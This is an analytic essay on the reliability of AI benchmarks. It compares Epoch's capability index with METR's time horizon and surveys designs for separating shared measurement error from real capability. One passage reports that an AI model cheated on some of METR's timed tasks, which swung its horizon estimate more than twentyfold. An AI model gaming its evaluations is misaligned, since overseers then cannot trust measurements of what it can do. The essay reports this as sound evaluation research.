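| Source | Share of all variance | Share without benchmark difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | – |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 15% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 7% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 3% |
| Combinations that don't involve the benchmark | 12.5% | 22% |
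| Combinations that involve the benchmark | 14.8% | 26% |
| Residual | 15.0% | 26% |

Contributor, architecture, deployment type and their combinations affect a model's scores on all six benchmarks alike, and together account for 27.2% of the variance. The residual and the combinations that involve the benchmark account for another 29.8%, which is divided by six when averaging over the six benchmarks. The reliability of the six-benchmark average is therefore 27.2/(27.2 + 29.8/6), or about 0.85.

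But errors shared by all six benchmarks, such as those from a harness that suits some architectures better than others, count as signal here. The reliability as a measure of capability could therefore be below 0.85.

The contributor effect is especially hard to interpret because some accounts may have better training methods and others may have leaked data, and both would raise scores on all six benchmarks. Even if leaks caused the whole effect, they would account for about a third of the variance that the benchmarks share (8.6 of 27.2). In the question-level analysis, which adjusts for model size and deployment type, contributors explained only 3.0% of the variance in abilities.

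*AI Cartography* emphasizes that contributors mattered more than architecture, and this order held under three ways of grouping the models. The difference is uncertain, though, because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 3% to 13% for contributors and from 2% to 10% for architecture.

### Why the top of the leaderboard changed

The top 1% of the leaderboard contained about 43 models. Only one of them stayed in the top 1% when the researchers ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of average score. The overall ranking was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two orders. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed in that group, and 64% of those in the bottom 1% stayed in theirs.

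So much change at the top is surprising, because about 20 of the 43 models would have stayed there if both rankings came from normally distributed scores with the same overall correlation.

*AI Cartography* concludes that top positions are very sensitive to noise, but rankings could also change because the leaderboard's average includes benchmark-specific abilities that the estimate of general ability leaves out. These abilities were most distinct on IFEval and MATH, where their reliability was 0.68 and 0.62, compared with at most 0.29 on the other four benchmarks. A model tuned for instructions and mathematics could therefore rank lower on general ability than on the leaderboard, even if its scores were accurate.

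The top models may also have been closely related, since many entries on the leaderboard were modified versions of the same few base models. If most of the 43 came from one base model, they could all have dropped for the same reason, and the 42 departures would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Researchers also use the term "correlated errors" when different models give the same wrong answer to a question. Kim and colleagues measured this for 349 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 12,032 questions and 71 models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard on 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

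When two models on the Open LLM Leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Expected agreement was about 74% for two HELM models from different companies that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

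Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions, and two models both give the true answer to all of them. Suppose also that their other mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model scores 60%, they will give the same answer on 52% of the questions both are marked wrong on. If each scores 90%, that figure rises to 97%, because the key is wrong on most of the questions they both miss. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even models with independent errors would agree more often than random choice predicts.

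Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a similar result for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about real events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But this measure is high for almost any two sensible forecasters, because an unexpected outcome makes both wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

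Neither result implies that benchmarks share errors. Kim and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same questions. The shared error c depends on whether the models that score higher on benchmark A than their capability predicts also do so on benchmark B. If all 40 models made exactly the same mistakes, they would all have the same score and c would be zero.

Because models are similar to one another, fewer of them are independent than the total count. *AI Cartography* sorts its models into 54 families at the broadest level. If all 4,287 models were independent, a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks would have a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.74. If each family counted as one independent model, the interval would be 0.57 to 0.83. The right width is probably somewhere in between, because models within a family do differ. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates don't show where,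 because they describe answers to individual questions and not how a model's total scores vary between benchmarks.

### How far the evidence reaches for frontier models

The Open LLM Leaderboard has since shut down, and it covered only open models submitted by March 2025. Most leading models today are closed, and their answers to individual questions are rarely public. OpenAI's leak tests covered models from three leading companies, but newer models have since replaced those models, and the tests didn't measure how much each model had gained from the leaks.

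Running every model with the same setup can also produce correlated errors. CAIS uses a uniform setup for all models on SWE-bench Pro to make the comparison fair, since developers then can't favor their own models with a better harness. But if a suite used one setup for all of its benchmarks, a model that worked badly with that setup would lose points on every one.

Too few frontier models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate c. The four-benchmark test needs more than 200 models to detect an error covariance of 15, and the residual correlations in Zhu's much larger collection of scores were too sparse to analyze. With a dozen frontier models, the interval around the correlation of 0.34 between A and B includes zero, so it is hard to establish that the two benchmarks are correlated at all, let alone how much of the correlation comes from shared error.

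## Do Epoch's index and METR's time horizon confirm each other?

The two measures agree fairly well about how capable different models are, and both suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024. But their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures join easier tests to harder ones, and the best models moved to the harder tests at about the time of the apparent speed-up.

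Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, whereas METR, a research non-profit, runs its own tasks and estimates how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. We can treat the index and the time horizon as two instruments, like A and B. Their agreement is then good evidence about capability only if their errors are unrelated.

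### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

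Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch's index, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

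Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1. Its chance of success is 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a 60-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. With a β of 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, but the model would reach 80% only on tasks shorter than 4 minutes.

One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR, describes the time horizon as the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It isn't the length of time a model can work on its own, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

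The formula is nearly the same as the one behind Epoch's index. The main difference is that METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers the difficulty of each benchmark from models' scores. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes combining the two by estimating how long tasks take people from how well models do on them. This could extend time horizons to benchmarks that nobody has timed. But a horizon calculated that way would depend on the same kind of data as Epoch's index, so it would be a poor check on the index.

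### How well does the index predict the horizon?

Ho and colleagues compared METR's horizons with the capability scores from their early version of the index. They used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to test it. The line explained 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). In minutes, it is

horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

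In the formula, each extra unit of capability makes the horizon 40 times longer. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours.

The two measures don't share tasks, so the same lucky answers can't raise a model's result on both. METR's suite isn't among the 38 benchmarks in the analysis, although several of them, such as Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, involve similar work.

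The 0.85 is an imprecise estimate. A footnote in the paper implies that about 26 models had both measures, which leaves about ten for the test. With ten independent models, a squared correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.96. Single benchmarks usually predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 of 38 that had enough models in common with METR. SWE-bench Verified predicted it worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though it tests software engineering.

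The models also cover a wide range of capability, which makes a high correlation more likely. Ho and colleagues' top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another. Their formula converts that gap to a 2.1-fold difference in time horizon, which is no larger than METR's usual error in one direction. We therefore can't tell from a strong correlation across all the models whether the index and the horizon rank the leading models in the same order.

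An informal forecast from February 2026 shows how unstable such predictions can be at the frontier. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index, fitted it to eight models' horizons, and predicted a much longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.3-Codex. After Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding its scores put Codex slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had changed. The new scores made ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, look easier, and the prediction for Opus depended heavily on its high score there.

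### The apparent acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, and calls its index result consistent with METR's data.

METR's own figures suggest a larger change. METR (2026) published a revised set of horizons, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The horizon doubled about every 196 days when measured from 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024.

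Ho and colleagues' results appear to strongly confirm METR's. They estimated that frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterwards. Their formula converts these rates into doubling times of 195 days and 100 days, close to METR's 196 and 89.

However, part of this match is built in, because Ho and colleagues chose the 3.69 in the formula to fit METR's horizons. Only the ratio between the two rates does not depend on the conversion. It is just under 2 for the index and 2.2 for METR's figures, but 1.4 in Epoch's analysis of the horizon. So both measures show that progress sped up, but the estimates of how much do not match closely.

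Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also produces many false positives. In simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. A single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration on three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combined mathematics index. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

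The fourth measure came from WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted best.

### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a change in the tests could have produced both accelerations.

Lewis starts with the benchmarks in Epoch's index. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onward, and most of them test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. Developers were training reasoning models to do these things, so the new models improved quickly on the new tests. Because the index gives each model only one capability number, it can account for the fast improvement either by raising the newer models' capability or by giving the newer benchmarks steeper slopes. If the slopes accounted for all of it, the index would show no acceleration. Lewis suspects that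 the fit did some of both.

The slopes are consistent with this. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. They are about twice as steep without the penalty that pulls all the slopes toward zero.

METR's suite also has a join, but between short and long tasks rather than old and new ones. It combines 66 very short tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), each roughly a single step of a programmer's work, with 157 longer software tasks from HCAST and 5 research engineering problems. Lewis observes that models' total scores began to rise faster after passing about 25%, roughly where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

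He has a reason to expect HCAST tasks to separate models more sharply. Suppose a long task consists of ten steps and a model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds on 90% of single steps will complete the task 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). A model that succeeds on 95% will complete it 60% of the time, so a 5-point advantage on single steps becomes a 25-point advantage on the long task. Part of this increase arises because scores flatten near 100%, but the gap is still about 1.4 times as large on the long task when measured on the scale ln(p/(1 − p)), which removes the flattening.

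Total scores matter because METR's horizon follows them closely. Lewis finds that the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 points. If scores rise faster after the join only because the HCAST tasks are more sensitive, the doubling time will shorten even if the models are improving at the same rate.

In that case, the index and the horizon would share an error, and comparing them with each other couldn't reveal it.

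Lewis doesn't claim to have shown that this happened. He points out that newer benchmarks may really be more sensitive, in which case the steeper slopes are correct and the index has already adjusted for them. Older benchmarks could also have shallow slopes because most models in the data are too strong for them. He looked for the pattern after seeing the acceleration, and he calls his slope comparison ad hoc.

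Commenters on Lewis's essay mostly accepted the general point about scales. One argued that the index and the horizon are the same measurement in different units, because steady growth in one is equivalent to exponential growth in the other. Lewis says something similar, but it doesn't answer the objection, because converting units can't show whether a bend that appears on both scales came from the models or from the tests. Another commenter compared the problem to temperature, where scientists also had to choose a scale, and suggested judging measures by whether they predict outcomes people care about. Neither measure has yet passed a demanding test of that kind.

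### Do Epoch's other measures settle it?

WeirdML is a useful check because it is a single benchmark and has no join. Lewis's account predicts no acceleration on WeirdML, and it shows none.

Alternatively, Epoch suggests, progress could have sped up on most programming tasks but not on WeirdML's. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. The result fits both accounts, so it is weak evidence for either.

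The mathematics index did accelerate, but it also combines older and newer tests. Its one benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. Lewis thinks the bend in the mathematics index is smaller than the one in the main index, as he would expect from the smaller difference in slopes. But he judged this by eye and admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

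The acceleration could also be real but narrow. Epoch notes that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results during training. According to METR's post, horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a 40-fold difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

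### Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

Suppose general ability raises scores on old and new tests by 8 points a year. The new tests also reward a reasoning skill, which adds another 7 points a year while it is improving. The table shows the hypothetical growth in points per year before and after 2024.

| What changed in 2024 | Old tests throughout | New tests throughout | Old tests, then new |
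|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as reasoning was already improving | 8, then 8 | 15, then 15 | 8, then 15 |
| Reasoning began to improve | 8, then 8 | 8, then 15 | 8, then 15 |
| General ability sped up to 15 | 8, then 15 | 8, then 15 | 8, then 15 |

The last column, which resembles Epoch's index, is the same in every row, but only the first row is a pure artefact. In the second row, progress did speed up for people who care about reasoning, but not for those interested only in what the old tests measure.

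Researchers could distinguish the rows by running the new tests on old models and the old tests on new models. But old models score near zero on many of the new tests, and new models score near 100% on many of the old ones. The best tests to use here have questions of widely varying difficulty, so that both groups score between these extremes.

If METR's join caused the bend in the horizon, the trend for a series of models should bend when the series reaches a score of about 25%, whatever the date. The trend for small or cheap models should therefore bend later, because they reach that score later than frontier models do. If a change in training caused the bend, models trained in the new way should improve faster even when they are all on the same side of the join.

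Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rose by 0.21 units in the 15 months between GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.28 units in the next eight months, to GPT-4.5. None of these is a reasoning model, yet the yearly rate more than doubled. Faster progress in general or the change in benchmarks could explain this. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and in Epoch's larger analysis, one straight line fitted the non-reasoning models well.

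The most direct check on METR's side would be to calculate the trend from HCAST tasks alone. Lewis notes that METR's original paper did this and found a steeper trend, as his account predicts. But the important question is whether the HCAST trend itself bends in 2024, and that would be hard to tell because the older models solve so few of these tasks. The METR post's author says the error bars become very wide without SWAA.

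### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found a different irregularity in METR's scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to 26 AI models' results on the 228 tasks. The new curve predicted held-out results better. It was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones.

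A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although it is also a tenfold increase.

Frontier models crossed the flat stretch at about the time in dispute. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Ho and colleagues' formula gives 46 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The increase in the horizon probably overstates how much models improved between those dates.

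But the flat stretch can't explain the whole acceleration, because growth was also faster after it than before it. The horizon grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, doubling roughly every seven months. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, when METR published its paper, and the horizon grew about sixfold in the next nine months, doubling every three and a half months. This comparison doesn't answer Lewis, though, because the earlier period depends mainly on SWAA tasks and the later one on HCAST tasks.

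### How uncertain is the horizon itself?

METR's time horizon estimates are very uncertain for individual models. METR's post gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author says he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR identifies task selection as the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data for fitting the strongest models' curves. METR also corrects a mistake in the fitting method that had made the curves too shallow and lengthened recent models' horizons, which shortens those horizons by up to 20%.

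In one experiment in the note, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, METR could fit a steeper curve, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

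METR attributes the problem to the shape of the curve, which predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. Lewis sees it as a sign that SWAA and HCAST tasks need different slopes. On either view, a single curve per model doesn't describe both short and long tasks well. When METR compared several alternatives, the one that best predicted results on unseen task families used the same slope for every model. The note's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under that method.

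A few tasks can also change a model's time horizon a lot. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on the research engineering problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their listed times, for the same reason that the top scorer on a benchmark has probably been lucky. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizon changed, and projected the trend back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule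 out any reduction from zero to 60%.

How METR scores cheating can matter more than all of this. In June 2026, its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, a difference of 0.86 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about four fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

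A factor-of-two error matters much less for the long-term trend. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If the last value were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would be 79 or 101 days, both still far from 196 days.

An error that affects all the long tasks is more serious. METR's post includes a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

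METR's revision of its task suite shows that the choice of tasks affects the trend. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days under the previous version and 89 days under the new one, so the same models appeared to improve about 22% faster. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revision is a documented case of the kind of effect Lewis describes, though it doesn't prove him right about 2024.

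### What the newer figures add

The index has kept rising at about the same rate. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the index's frontier had risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Two years of steady growth make it unlikely that a few unusual models created the faster trend. But a lasting change in the benchmarks would also produce a lasting change in the slope, so the extra data are consistent with both Lewis's explanation and Epoch's.

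METR's horizon can't be used to check this period. Nguyen and Fithian report that the published series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR's latest horizon was about 17 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

Globaia also reports that in November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast AI research is accelerating at Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index for the trend in benchmark scores, so any acceleration in that trend is further evidence from a benchmark index, not independent confirmation from METR's timed tasks.

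## Which evaluation designs separate shared error from shared capability?

Published scores rarely settle whether two measures agree because of capability or because of a shared error, as the comparison of Epoch's index with METR's time horizon showed. Researchers who run the tests themselves can change one possible source of error, such as the harness or the questions, and check whether the benchmarks still agree as closely.

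### Several abilities measured by several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait, such as honesty, and a method of measuring it, such as a questionnaire. Either can make people's scores differ, so researchers separate the two by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

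Suppose that in the running example A tests mathematics and B tests coding, both with multiple-choice questions. The researchers add C, which tests mathematics through agent tasks, and D, which tests coding through agent tasks. General capability contributes 65 to the covariance of every pair. Sharing a method adds 15, which is the shared error covariance of A and B from earlier. Mathematics skill adds 8 to the covariance of A and C, and coding skill adds 16 to the covariance of B and D. The variance is 100 for A and C and 120 for B and D.

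| Pair | What they share besides general capability | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Mathematics | 73 | 0.73 |
| B and D | Coding | 81 | 0.68 |
| A and B | Multiple choice | 80 | 0.73 |
| C and D | Agent tasks | 80 | 0.73 |
| A and D | Nothing | 65 | 0.59 |
| B and C | Nothing | 65 | 0.59 |

Campbell and Fiske look for four patterns. Tests of the same ability by different methods should correlate substantially, and here they do (0.73 and 0.68). These correlations should be higher than those between tests that share neither ability nor method (0.59), and they are. They should also be higher than the correlations between different abilities measured by the same method, but mathematics only ties and coding falls short, so the method matters about as much as the ability. Finally, the abilities should relate to one another in the same way under every method, but checking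 this takes at least three abilities.

The table also shows the size of the shared error, which is 15, because A and B have a covariance of 80 while the pairs that share only capability have 65. The earlier four-benchmark test would show only that some pairs share more than capability. Here the researchers know which pairs share a method because they designed the tests that way.

A more precise calculation starts with the gap between each model's multiple-choice score and its agent score. If the method matters, models with a large gap in mathematics (A − C) will tend to have a large gap in coding (B − D). The covariance of the two gaps is

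Cov(A − C, B − D) = 80 + 80 − 65 − 65 = 30

Half of this is 15, the average shared error of the two methods. With 40 models, the estimate has a standard error of about 6, compared with 13 for the four-benchmark test, because subtraction cancels general capability. About 35 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting the shared error. The cancellation is exact only if the loadings are equal, but small differences add little bias. If the agent tasks had loadings of 0.8, the estimate would be too high by only 1.3.

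Psychologists found large method effects when they applied this design. In one early study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. Ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test was unreliable, but correcting for that with Spearman's formula raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27.

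The design can't identify an error that affects both methods. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Tests that shared neither subject nor question type correlated at 0.47 on average, which is 61% of the average reliability of 0.77. By the same calculation, question type accounted for about 21% of the reliable variance and subject for about 12%. The 61% could reflect general technical competence, but because all the questions were multiple choice, it could also reflect skill at taking such tests. Campbell and Fiske call this general factor uninterpretable until someone adds more varied methods. The 65 in the running example is ambiguous in the same way.

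As with noise, what counts as a method effect depends on the researcher's purpose. Skill at using tools is a source of error in C only if the researcher wants to measure mathematical knowledge alone.

### Method effects in language models

Desai and colleagues, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to existing benchmarks. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they examined what predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Sharing a score format (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response judged by a language model) predicted agreement more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than testing the same concept (0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language-model judge, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and slightly negative for concept.

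This is the best evidence so far that the way a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. However, existing benchmarks don't test every concept in every format. If most of the benchmarks scored by a judge test refusal, for example, a difference between refusal and reasoning could look like an effect of the judge. Format can also change which ability is tested, since picking the safe answer from a list may take different skills from declining a request.

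Tests of social bias give a cleaner comparison, because the same benchmark often covers both race and gender. Desai and colleagues found that race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model could miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

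Other applications to language models concern personality. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two personality questionnaires and required correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by an average of at least 0.40. But a habit of choosing agreeable answers could affect scores on both questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also included a more independent check, comparing questionnaire scores with ratings of 2,500 responses to prompts designed to elicit behavior.

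In that study, no judge model rated models from its own company. For example, judges from OpenAI and Anthropic rated Gemini responses. This prevents judges from favoring their own company's models, but different models then face different judges. If one judge is stricter, the models it rates will look worse unless the researchers adjust for strictness.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using wording and language as the methods. If a model correctly answers a question about a Bengali idiom in English but not in Bengali, the English score alone would overstate its ability. Whether this gap is a method effect again depends on the evaluation's purpose, since reading Bengali is itself a useful ability.

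### Two reporters on the same twins

Economists have used a similar idea to deal with errors in survey answers. In *Estimates of the Economic Returns to Schooling*, Ashenfelter and Krueger (1994) estimated how much an extra year of education raises wages by comparing identical twins, who share their genes and usually their upbringing. Twins often have similar amounts of schooling, so reporting errors can be large relative to the true difference between them. Each twin therefore reported both their own schooling and their sibling's.

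Suppose twin 1 has 16 years of schooling and twin 2 has 14. Twin 1 exaggerates everyone's schooling by a year, while twin 2 is accurate.

| | Twin 1's schooling | Twin 2's schooling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Twin 1's reports | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Twin 2's reports | 16 | 14 | 2 |

The difference in schooling is 17 − 14 = 3 using each twin's report about themselves, and 16 − 15 = 1 using each twin's report about the other. Twin 1's exaggeration raises the first figure and lowers the second, so their errors are correlated. If both reports come from the same twin, the exaggeration cancels, and the other twin's reports give a second measurement with a separate error. Either measurement can then serve as an instrumental variable for the other. After correcting for measurement error, Ashenfelter and Krueger estimated that a year of schooling raises wages by 12%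 to 16%.

In AI evaluation, the two models correspond to the twins and two harnesses correspond to the reporters. A launch announcement in which each company's model runs in its own harness is like each twin reporting their own schooling. A better design runs both models on benchmark A in one harness and both on benchmark B in another. A harness that lowers every model's score by five points then leaves the gap between the two models unchanged, and a harness that favors one model affects the gap on only one benchmark. Using different graders and question sources for A and B separates grader and question errors in the same way.

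If the harness causes all of the shared error of 15, moving B to a different harness lowers its covariance with A from 80 to 65. But the covariance would also fall to 65 if the new harness reduced B's loading from 1 to 0.81. Running both benchmarks in both harnesses and comparing the gaps, as in the calculation with multiple-choice and agent tasks, is therefore safer. With the noise between replicates assumed earlier (10 points of variance on A and 12 on B), detecting an error of 15 would take about 21 independent models, and detecting an error of 5 would take about 80.

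The design doesn't remove real differences that affect both measurements. *Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* points out that if the more educated twin is also more able, correcting for reporting errors increases the bias from ability. Suppose schooling really raises wages by 10% a year and differences in ability add 2 percentage points. If the reported difference in schooling has a reliability of 0.75, the uncorrected estimate is 9%, of which 1.5 points come from ability. The correction raises the estimate to 12% and the ability bias to 2 points. Rouse's *Further Estimates of the Economic Return to Schooling* added three more years of the same survey and found a lower return, about 10%.

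Similarly, if scores on benchmarks A and B both depend on a narrow mathematics skill, changing the harness won't stop that skill from adding to their covariance.

### Questions that no model has seen

Researchers can test for leaked questions by writing new ones. Suppose A* and B* are fresh versions of A and B that run in the same harness with the same grader. A model that had seen the old questions should do worse on the fresh ones, and if leaks affected both benchmarks, the drops will be related:

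Cov(A − A*, B − B*) = shared error from leaks

General capability and any stable effects of the harness or grader cancel out. In the earlier example, where half the models had seen leaked questions from both benchmarks, this covariance is 15. With 200 questions on each test, detecting it would take about 50 independent models. If every model's score drops by the same amount, that implies only that the new questions are harder.

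*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArxivRoll, a system that automatically turns passages from recent research papers into new multiple-choice questions. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the sentence that comes next. The researchers plan to create a new set every six months. They keep each set private until they have tested the models, then publish it so that others can check the results, and never use it again.

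To measure how much public benchmarks overestimate a model, they calculate a "rugged score". For a public and a private benchmark in the same field, it is

2 × (public score − private score)/(public score + private score)

A model that scores 80% on the public benchmark and 60% on the private one gets 0.29, but this doesn't mean that 29% of its score comes from cheating. Ordering sentences from a research paper is a different task from answering exam questions, and a model could do worse at it without having seen any exam. The measure is more useful for comparing models on the same pair of benchmarks, though even then a difference may reflect separate skills. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games than on its public ones is ambiguous in the same way. New questions in the same format and of similar difficulty would test for leaks better.

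To check whether the random choices in their generator mattered, Liang and colleagues produced the computer science questions 32 times from the same papers. The standard deviation of Llama 3 8B's score was below one point. This shows that the generator is consistent, but a different selection of papers could change the score by more.

The private questions' rank correlations with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, were between 0.61 and 0.76. The paper presents this as evidence that the questions measure real ability. However, the three types of private question correlated with one another at 0.86. These types share a source and the multiple-choice format, so part of their closer agreement may be a method effect.

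Concern about leaks dates back to at least 2023. Liang and colleagues cite a study from that year in which special fine-tuning let a 13-billion-parameter Llama model match GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU. In 2026, OpenAI's tests of SWE-bench Verified found more direct evidence of leaks in leading models.

Questions are also fresh only for models trained before the source material appeared. A set based on papers from 2024 may be new to one model and familiar to another, which would create the kind of error the set was meant to remove. Fresh questions also don't help if a developer trained its models for a particular style of question, because the advantage carries over to new questions in that style.

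### Results outside the benchmarks

All of these designs compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Comparing scores with an external criterion, such as performance in a real job, can show whether they predict something users care about, which even perfectly reliable scores might not do.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmarks with human preferences. More than 2,100 people judged conversations with Llama 2 chat models against conversations with GPT-3.5. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these judgments, but judgments of safety and of responses to adversarial prompts tended to correlate negatively with benchmark scores, and judgments of language assistance were unrelated to most benchmarks.

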